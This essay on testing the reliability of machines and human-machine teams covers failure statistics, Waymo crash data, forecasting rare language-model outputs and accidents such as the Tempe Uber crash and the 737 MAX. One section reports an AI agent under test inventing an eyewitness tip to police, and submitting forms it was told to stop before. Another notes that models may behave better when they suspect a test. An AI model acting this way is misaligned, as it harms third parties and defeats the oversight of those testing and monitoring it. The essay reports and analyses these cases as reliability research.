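The rule of three works only if the conditions in which people will use the machine occur about as often in the trials as they will in use. Suppose the radar machine misses one fast vehicle in 10,000 and one slow vehicle in 100. Slow vehicles make up 1 per cent of the trials, but half of the traffic where the team will work. The machine then fails about once in 5,000 trials, and will more likely than not get through 3,000 trials without a failure. If it does, the testers will report a failure rate below one in a thousand, although the rate in use will be about five in a thousand.

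For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini treat reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that no method existed for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Littlewood thinks testers can reproduce the conditions of use fairly well in some industries, including avionics and nuclear power, where engineers have long simulated operation accurately. Engineers have no such experience with a new kind of machine.

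The trials must also be independent. Suppose the radar team ran its 3,000 trials over 30 days, 100 a day, and the machine fails only in certain weather. All the trials on one day share the same weather, so the testers have sampled the weather only 30 times. By the rule of three, they can conclude only that the machine fails on fewer than about 10 per cent of days, which is much weaker assurance than a failure rate below one in a thousand trials.

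Lastly, the system must stay the same. A fix can introduce a new bug, possibly a worse one, and the program's earlier record cannot rule this out. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the program as new after every fix and count only the time it has run without failure since. Updates to a deployed machine raise the same problem.

### When failures are rare and varied

A machine may have many faults that each seldom cause a failure. Littlewood reproduces data on nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. If a product contained 1,000 such faults, together they would cause a failure about every five years. Nearly every failure would come from a different fault, so fixing any one of them would barely change the failure rate.

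Testers can estimate what share of future failures will come from causes they have not yet seen. Suppose the radar machine failed 20 times in 2,000 trials. Strong echoes from buildings caused eight failures, hills caused five, trees caused three, and four other causes produced one each. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. Here that is 4/20, so about 20 per cent of future failures should come from unseen causes.

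We can see why this works by setting aside each of the 20 failures in turn and checking whether its cause appears among the other 19. If trees caused the failure, it does, because trees also caused two of the others. Only the four failures whose causes occurred once would have come as a surprise, and they make up 20 per cent of the total.

Suppose the engineers fix all seven known causes perfectly. The machine used to fail in 1 per cent of trials, and about a fifth of that risk remains, so it will still fail about once in 500 trials. But if the testers rerun their old 2,000 trials, the machine will pass every one, and a tester who carelessly applied the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.15 per cent, or one in 667. The old trials are no longer a fair sample, because the engineers have fixed the cause of every failure in them.

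With only 20 failures, the estimate is rough. It also depends on how finely the testers sort the causes. If they put the four one-off failures under "other", no cause appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero.

### The driverless car record

Driverless cars now offer an unusually good chance to compare this arithmetic with a real record. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

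No fleet was likely to be perfect, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to show that a fleet with a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers was safer. For 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for 100 cars driving around the clock. Google's 55 test cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before releasing them.

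Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This is close to RAND's 275 million, but federal crash reports for the year to May 2026 include one death, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a news article. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was hit by another car. RAND's benchmark counts deaths no matter who was to blame. Even if this were the only death on record, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human figure. The mileage alone therefore does not yet show that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers.

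For injuries, the evidence is far stronger. Waymo compares its crash rates per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The bottom row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. RAND had estimated that demonstrating a 20 per cent reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles. Waymo has driven further than that, and a large reduction is easier to detect than a small one.

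The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own comparison using about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. It counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the difference varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

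Critics have also questioned the comparison with the average driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an objection that new cars full of sensors are bound to do better than a population that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the figures may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. If so, the software deserves less credit, but the passengers are just as safe. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, criticizes aggregate figures because they can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases.

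Koopman's point matters more for reliance, because the record covers only certain conditions. Waymo notes that its cities get little or no snow, and its comparison leaves out motorways and does not adjust for the time of day. In May 2026, the company paused its motorway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no such incidents in Phoenix. Waymo also approves each software release separately, so the 271 million miles probably come from many versions.

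Statistics give good reason to expect fewer injuries with Waymo's cars than with human drivers on city streets like those the cars already use. Collecting that evidence took hundreds of millions of miles of driving after the cars' release to the public, much as RAND expected.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model can collect the equivalent of those miles quickly, since popular models answer billions of queries a day, but developers test them on only a few hundred or a few thousand queries. If each query had a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, developers would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answers in 1,000 tests, while users would get about 100,000 per billion queries.

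*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each test. The rule of three uses only whether a trial passed or failed. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that produced a harmless answer may still have had a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by asking the same query many times or, for a specific harmful answer, by reading off the probability the model assigns to those words.

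They then look at how the risk of the worst query grows with the sample size. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 might typically have a 10⁻⁹ probability of eliciting the harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries. It would be 4 for 10,000 queries and about 2.7 for 100,000, which is a probability of roughly one in 460. Somebody who repeated that last query a few hundred times would probably get the harmful answer, although none appeared in the tests.

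The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. The points should lie close to a straight line, which the researchers fit to the ten highest scores and extend.

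Their main tests used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, their forecasts of the riskiest query's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries were too low 72 per cent of the time.

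A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but the forecast is still much more useful for deciding whether to release a model than a report of no failures. The method is an extrapolation, like the reliability growth models, but it extends two or three orders of magnitude beyond the data instead of eleven, and the researchers could check it against larger samples. Because the line depends on ten queries, a slightly different test set can change the forecast considerably.

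Measuring a very small elicitation probability by repeating the same question takes a very large number of queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to sample rare events. Such methods are hard to apply directly to text because it changes in whole words, not gradually, so this one works on the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the text. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues could use its estimates.

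All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the system receives in use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption, and for misuse they consider only attackers who do not adapt to the answers they get. A persistent attacker who learns from each refusal will find worse queries than a random sample contains.

Successful tests are also less informative if a model can tell tests from real use and behaves better when it suspects a test, just as a survey of speeding is less informative if carried out from a marked police car. More tests would narrow the bound on how often the model misbehaves when it suspects a test, but users need to know how often it misbehaves the rest of the time. This would matter less if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use, but the tests alone can't show whether it is. Developers can also monitor a model in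 use, typically by having another AI review its actions and written reasoning. But the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports from its pre-release testing that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Assurance cases

One reply is that test statistics can be combined with other evidence. An assurance case, like the one suggested earlier for the radar team, is a structured argument that draws on tests, analysis and design evidence. Engineers usually call it a safety case when it concerns safety. Waymo's safety case describes how the system works, how the company validated it, and the test results. The company uses it to decide whether a release is safe enough, then checks that decision against its crash statistics.

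A good argument can support a stronger claim than testing could. Littlewood gives an example based on the Sizewell B reactor, where a complex software system shuts the reactor down in an emergency and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. Suppose that tests support a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands for the software. The backup may be simple enough for engineers to prove its design correct, but they allow a one-in-100 chance that it contains a flaw after all. Assume the worst, that a flawed backup always fails exactly when the software does. Then

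P(both fail) = P(software fails) × P(backup is flawed) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

provided that a flaw in the backup is independent of failures in the software. Littlewood finds this more plausible than assuming that two programs fail independently. Demonstrating the same figure by testing would take about 4.6 million clean demands, where the software's share of the argument takes 46,000.

Claiming only the failure rates they can justify also helps engineers decide what to improve. Ashmore describes a system that fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². Engineers often give software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C seem the only part worth improving. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, it and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C, so the effort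 should go into the software or its backup.

The main criticism of assurance cases is that nobody has a reliable way to add up the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people usually combine it in an "informal, non rigorous, and often unconvincing manner". It is hard to say how much confidence a successful test run, a careful development process and a partial proof should each give, and harder to say how far they overlap. For example, if a program has already passed a long series of tests, it is unclear how much more confident one should be on learning that an analysis of its code found nothing wrong.

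Formal methods of combining evidence help less than one might hope. Suppose a company has used the same development process on eight products, all of which met their targets. For an observer with no earlier opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the next product's chance of success at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 per cent. That leaves a 10 per cent chance that it misses its target, before allowing for any differences between the new product and the old ones. They think adding a long test without failures strengthens the case, but not dramatically.

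In practice, experts judge what the evidence supports. At Sizewell B, they had evidence from the development process, from an analysis that could not handle some of the more complex code, and from intensive tests that were not statistically representative of real demands. They agreed that this evidence supported a figure of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the original target of one in 10,000. When engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant, they found that one in 1,000 was enough. The experts deserve credit for being willing to lower the figure, though it would be hard to show from the evidence why it should be one in 1,000 rather than one in 300.

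Littlewood observes that expert judgement has a mixed record. Civil aircraft have mostly been as safe in service as engineers predicted, but equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. He thinks researchers should study how far to trust such judgements, and points to a worrying study that found physicists were overconfident in their own.

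## How does adding a human change the ways a system can fail?

The software at Sizewell B shuts down the reactor without waiting for approval, and a Waymo car has nobody at the wheel. When a machine shares its task with a person, that person's state also affects whether the system fails. Suppose the radar testers add five conditions for the operator: workload, experience, sleep the night before, time since the last real threat, and opinion of the software. If each can take five values, the number of combinations is multiplied by 5⁵, or 3,125. At one test a second, trying them all would take more than nine billion years instead of three million.

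In theory, covering arrays handle this growth well. NIST's array for every set of four conditions has 8,550 tests when there are 40 conditions, so 25 conditions need no more than that. But each test now needs a person. At 20 minutes a run, 8,550 runs would take one operator about a year and a half of full-time work, and testers would learn little about novices because the operator would soon become experienced. Testers can set a detection threshold exactly and reset it before each run, but they can't reset a person's experience and can only roughly control how tired someone is.

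People also react to the machine, so improving one half of a team can make the whole team perform worse. In an invented example, the radar software cues the operator to 80 per cent of threats, and the operator acts on 90 per cent of those cues, so the team deals with 72 per cent of threats. Engineers then lower the software's threshold, so it catches 90 per cent of threats but also produces many more false alarms. The operator begins to ignore some cues and acts on only 70 per cent of the real ones. A test of the software alone would show an improvement, but the team now deals with only 63 per cent of threats.

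### Finding out why the operator missed a threat

The five explanations that Sparrow and colleagues give for a missed threat follow the signal's path from the radar to the person. They look alike from outside because each time a threat appears and nobody responds. Engineers need a record of what happened at each stage to tell them apart.

If the radar never detected the truck, the truck will be missing from the raw radar data, and no change to the software or to the operator's training will help. If the truck is in the data, the engineers must next check how the software classified it. To do this, they must compare the software's internal record of its surroundings, which Sparrow and colleagues call a world model, with what was on the ground. This is hard because the record is rarely in a form that people can read.

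The software may also have classified the truck correctly and then rated it as not worth a cue, possibly because its world model was accurate but incomplete. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes badly on ice because its world model has no information about temperature or recent weather. Better reasoning about the information the model does have would not help.

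The last two explanations involve the operator. The software may have presented a cue poorly, such as by showing a small symbol on a crowded screen, or the cue may have been fine and the operator overlooked it. To tell which happened, testers have to record what the operator was looking at as well as what was on the screen. Even then, the distinction is partly a matter of opinion, because whether a cue that a tired operator overlooks counts as bad depends on how much we think a tired operator should notice.

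Once engineers know which stage failed, they still have to find out why. The cause could be a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm, poor training data, a badly designed display or inadequate operator training. A mistaken diagnosis can lead to an expensive fix that doesn't work. If the software never issued a cue, for instance, the operator could repeat the training course and still miss the same trucks.

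### Two good plans that fail together

A team can fail even when no stage is faulty. Sparrow and colleagues point out that a team may have several plans that would each succeed, yet fail because the person follows one while the machine follows another. It is then hard to blame either for the failure.

Suppose two trucks approach, and the operator and the software can each deal with one. It doesn't matter who takes which. But if both go for the northern truck, the southern one gets through. Now suppose that each of them sensibly prefers the nearer truck, and picks it 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other. They pick the same truck with probability

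0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

so the team fails 82 per cent of the time. If engineers perfect the software so that it always picks the nearer truck, the team will fail 90 per cent of the time. Tested alone against a single truck, the operator and the software would both have passed every time.

A strict hierarchy, in which the machine does only what the operator tells it to, avoids this failure but gives up much of the benefit of a machine that can act by itself. Sparrow and colleagues therefore want designers to decide who does what, and when, as part of the machine's design, and to experiment with real operators early, because they have no theory that predicts which arrangement will work. Formal proof is not much help yet either. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from a robotics research programme at the US Naval Postgraduate School, states that engineers have no current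 method for turning a safety property of a whole system into software requirements they can verify, particularly for human-machine teams.

### When every machine fails at once

Armies and companies have long relied on people making different mistakes. If ten lookouts each independently miss one truck in ten, all ten will miss the same truck only once in ten billion trucks. Ten copies of a program that misses one truck in ten would, given the same view, all miss the same one in ten. Both groups average one miss per truck, but the copies' misses all fall on the same trucks.

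Sparrow and colleagues call these coherent failures. They describe an image classifier that learned what a cat is from pictures of house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly on cougars, and so will every copy of it. The results would vary a little between real copies, because they'd see the cougar from different angles.

Identical machines also have an advantage, since one repair fixes a shared fault in all of them. But until somebody finds the fault, adding more copies gives little protection against it. Giving each machine its own operator should help if the operators' lapses are independent of the machines' faults and of each other. That independence isn't guaranteed, because one employer usually decides how all the operators are trained, scheduled and supervised.

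### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that filmed the operator.

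| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that is standing still | Looking down |
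| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second wait | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The software detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. It predicted where objects would go partly from where they had been, but it discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified her from "vehicle" to "other" or from "other" to "bicycle", it treated her as a new object, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

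Uber added the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. If the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The NTSB accepted that a short wait could be reasonable on technical grounds. But the wait made the operator the main protection in an emergency, when she had the least time to react and no warning.

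Only the first of the five explanations for a missed threat clearly didn't apply. The software misclassified the woman, judged that she was not in the way, and gave its alarm a fifth of a second before impact. The operator could have seen the woman through the windscreen but missed her.

Uber had also removed some protection. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had also put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes, until it gave both jobs to one person in the autumn of 2017.

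#### What the testers and the operator knew

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, some of them presumably with two people on board. The wait, the discarded history and the disabled brakes were the same on every run. The runs differed in whether somebody crossed away from a crosswalk and whether the operator was looking down. A covering array for pairs of conditions would have included that combination if anyone had listed both conditions. Testers could have tried it on a closed track with a dummy, so the enormous state space does not explain why Uber missed it.

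Uber's trainers knew that pedestrians sometimes cross outside crosswalks. Trainee operators practised on a closed course where some of the motorized dummies did this, and several operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. The operator in Tempe had taken this three-week training, which covered the system's limitations. Uber had told her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and not to use a phone.

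The operator had driven the route 73 times with the software in control. Even if all 73 loops had gone smoothly, she could have concluded only, by the rule of three, that the software got into serious trouble on fewer than about 4 per cent of loops. On the previous loop that night, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing had happened. She spent 34 per cent of the drive looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

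If the operator had been watching the road, she could have seen the woman. The view was clear for the whole 5.6 seconds, and the car was about 350 feet away when they began. At 44 miles an hour, a driver who took a slow 2.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road surface allowed would have stopped in about 235 feet. The operator could not have known that the software kept reclassifying something ahead, because it gave her no indication of this.

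The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. That ranking is debatable, because Uber had reason to know that its last safeguard, the operator, was unreliable. In the ten months before the crash, its occasional checks of in-car video had caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones. There is no evidence that Uber had ever looked at this operator's video.

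### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that several conditions had combined in the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft was descending towards the battery on a path that met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had little outside information to check the software's warning against.

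Testing had already exposed one of these weaknesses. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that the identification equipment had also performed poorly in many training exercises. Yet the crews had learned to trust the software, and their training had focused on recognising threats and spent little time on false alarms.

The crew could have known how rare enemy missiles were. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly aircraft for each missile. At that ratio, a system that mistook only one friendly aircraft in 4,000 for a missile would produce about as many false warnings as true ones. A crew told this would have had good reason to doubt any single warning. But this crew thought a missile was coming straight at them, and doubting a true warning could have killed them.

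### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Both had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

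Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and had tested it in a simulator. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the resulting movement as a familiar fault and switch off the motor responsible. Indonesian investigators found that this assumption followed industry guidelines but was wrong. A failed sensor that triggers MCAS also sets off a stall warning and makes the instruments disagree, and Boeing's tests had not reproduced these effects. Each problem was manageable alone, but the pilots had to deal with them all at once.

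The Indonesian crew had never been told about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. They could have learned something from the aircraft's previous flight, when the same fault occurred. The crew of that earlier flight, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and landed safely. But their log entry did not mention the continuous stall warning or the switches they had used.

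The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing and the regulator had sent out instructions after the first crash. They switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the controls back by hand. After they apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The instructions covered the failure from the first crash, but not its combination with high speed.

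### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent that operates websites by itself. The model had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. One page was about the murder and had a form for tips. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

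No single participant did anything obviously dangerous. The testers had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not told it to leave forms alone. The model produced the example of a task it had been asked for, and Anthropic reads the transcript as showing no attempt to deceive anyone. The police had put up a form that anybody could fill in.

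PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, an analysis by a law professor, argues that instructions to an agent are never complete, and that the model treated a list of forbidden actions as covering everything unacceptable. A human worker with the same list would have known not to invent an eyewitness account. This fits a warning from Sparrow and colleagues that when machines take over tasks from people, testers would have to check explicitly for mistakes that human common sense used to prevent.

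But a longer list would not have been enough. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had clear instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several because it wrongly expected one more confirmation page. The tip also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's explanation for most of the incidents it disclosed, that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, because in that case there was no restriction to work around.

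The people who could have stopped the model were not watching at the time. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model submitted the tip on 18 July, and that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had not noticed the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The operator's only contribution was a review of records 72 days after the submission, and a spam filter that nobody had designed for this purpose limited the harm.

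Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the incidents the company had found as minimal. That seems fair for the tip, but the delay would matter more on a larger scale. PhillyVoice calculates that if agents carry out a million tasks a day, an error that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will occur about 100 times a day. With a delay of 72 days, about 7,200 such errors would accumulate before anyone found the first. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removes the hazard from the tests but also makes them less realistic.

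### How testers try out whole teams

One response to failures like these is to test the person and the machine together as one system. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security, recommends doing this in conditions that match those of use. It criticizes the tendency to focus testing on the technology and consider the user late, if at all. It also warns against choosing measures such as speed and precision because they are easy to take, when what matters is whether the team accomplishes its mission.

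The US Air Force ran a series of trials of this kind in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, six teams from industry and one from the Air Force brought software to the third trial, in Las Vegas. The software helps draw up courses of action, which are plans for tasks such as moving aircraft to another base or attacking a distant target. American, Canadian and British operators used it in a simulated battle.

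People working without the software typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best machine reached 97 per cent.

These large differences may well reflect a real advantage, but the comparison is between the best machine and typical human performance, and DVIDS gives no figure for the other six machines. It also doesn't report how many plans the judges assessed, so we can't tell how precise the 97 per cent figure is. If 97 plans out of 100 were valid, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 99 per cent, but if 32 out of 33 were valid, it could be as low as 84 per cent.

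A more basic limitation is that the 97 per cent figure measures the machine's output, not the team's. To measure the team's, the testers would need to know what the operators did with the plans. The team would have done better than the machine if the operators checked the invalid 3 per cent and rejected them all, but worse if they hurried, chose by some rule of thumb and rejected mainly good plans. One operator, a lieutenant who had been sceptical at first, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point, which suggests that the operators did a good deal of work on them.

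She also said that she trusted the software more as she used it. That is encouraging if the software deserved it, but it is not evidence that her trust was calibrated. To measure calibration, the testers would have had to check whether operators trusted the bad plans less than the good ones.

The trial also left out some important conditions. The simulation could not fully include the weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The Air Force colonel in charge said his team had observed no hallucinations (outputs that an AI model makes up), but by the rule of three, finding none in 100 outputs would still be compatible with a rate of 3 per cent. A short trial in an office cannot reproduce months of routine use, exhausted crews or an enemy who has studied the software, which are some of the conditions in which the Patriot and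 Uber teams failed.

### Do people catch the machine's errors?

People remove failures as well as adding them. Accident investigations give a biased picture because when an operator catches an error, there is usually no accident to investigate. The Indonesian airliner would have been in serious danger a day earlier if its crew hadn't switched off the motor. In Tempe, some 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator took over within three seconds when Uber's software sounded an alert that it was handing back control.

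The difference between those three seconds and the crash suggests that people are useful when they know what to do and have time to do it. The earlier alert told her that something had changed and what to do, and a slightly slower response would not have been disastrous. Before the crash, she got no alert until it was too late. Even if the software had warned her as soon as it recognised the emergency, she would have had only 1.2 seconds. The third pilot on the Indonesian aircraft had the advantage of not having to fly it. People also need a way to act on what they notice, which the Ethiopian crew lacked by the end.

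An operator who corrects one error can also cause another. One of Uber's operators took over from the software to avoid a car that had strayed into the lane, and steered into a parked car. Taking over was probably the right decision, but interventions carry risks, and those risks matter more as machines improve.

Suppose that an operator catches 80 per cent of a machine's errors and corrects them, but also overrides 3 per cent of its correct outputs and gets those wrong. If the machine's error rate is e, the team's error rate is

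0.2e + 0.03(1 − e)

where the first term is the errors that the operator misses and the second is the errors that the operator introduces.

| Machine's error rate | Team's error rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 3.3% |
| 0.5% | 3.1% |

The operator greatly improves the two worse machines and harms the two better ones. An operator stops helping once the machine's error rate falls below about 3.6 per cent. These percentages count all errors equally, so an operator who raises the overall error rate could still be worth having if he or she catches the catastrophic errors. Otherwise, to improve a machine that is wrong once in 200 times, an operator who catches the same share of errors would have to override no more than about one in 250 of its correct outputs.

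## How do operators judge when to rely on a machine, and why do they misjudge it?

To improve on a machine's decisions, operators must identify the cases in which it is probably wrong and they are probably right. If they override a good machine too often, they do worse than it would alone, and if they never override it, they add nothing. When wrongly relying on the machine does as much harm as wrongly overriding it, the best rule is to rely on it whenever it is more likely to be right than the operator is, given what the operator can see.

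Suppose an operator is right in 85 per cent of cases, whatever the weather. The machine is always right except in fog, which makes up 10 per cent of cases, and in fog it is right half the time. Overall, then, it is right in 95 per cent of cases. The team's results depend on when the operator takes over:

| What the operator does | Cases the team gets right |
|---|---|
| Handles every case alone | 85% |
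| Always accepts the machine's answer | 95% |
| Takes over in fog | 98.5% |
| Takes over in rain (another 10% of cases) but not in fog | 93.5% |

As in the earlier radar example, an accurate average doesn't tell an operator when to take over. Both operators in the bottom two rows take over in one case in ten, and both may believe, correctly, that the machine is right 95 per cent of the time. But taking over in fog removes 70 per cent of the machine's errors, while taking over in rain leaves the team with 30 per cent more errors than the machine would make alone.

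As with the camouflaged truck, knowing where the machine fails does not help if the operator does no better there. Suppose fog is just as hard for the operator, who is right half the time in fog and about 89 per cent of the time elsewhere, which still averages 85 per cent. Taking over in fog then leaves the team's accuracy at 95 per cent. If the operator and the machine make mistakes independently, at least one of them is right in three out of four foggy cases, and some other clue might show which one to believe.

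The rule also leaves out the value of the operator's time. The National Academies point out that it can be right to rely on a machine that does a task worse than the operator would, if this frees the operator for something more important.

People seem to compare the machine with themselves, roughly as the rule requires. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each chose 30 times between answering a question themselves and letting an AI answer it. The estimated odds of letting the AI answer were about 20 per cent higher when participants thought it ten points more accurate, and about 14 per cent lower when they were ten points more confident in their own ability.

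Wickens notes in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* that the correlation between trust and reliance is often low. People may do a task themselves because they enjoy it, or use a machine they distrust because their employer insists. But when people do choose by comparing themselves with the machine, their choice can only be as good as their beliefs about where the machine fails.

### Which error boundaries can people learn?

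In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how the shape of a machine's error boundary affects what people learn about the machine. They paid online workers to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the worker could accept it or press a button to compute the right one. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, so it earns more than pressing the button only when p is above 80 per cent.

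The researchers made the task itself impossible to learn, so workers could earn money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong. Workers saw the result of each choice immediately. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Excluding them may make people look somewhat better at the task than they are.

Workers improved with practice, but they could take a while to learn even a simple boundary. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers about small blue ones, and lost money on those too. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds. With three features to consider, a single error on a small red circle has seven possible explanations: Marvin may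 fail on all small objects, all red ones, all circles, objects with a particular pair of these features, or only small red circles.

Workers scored lower when the boundary between Marvin's successes and failures was more complicated. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features.

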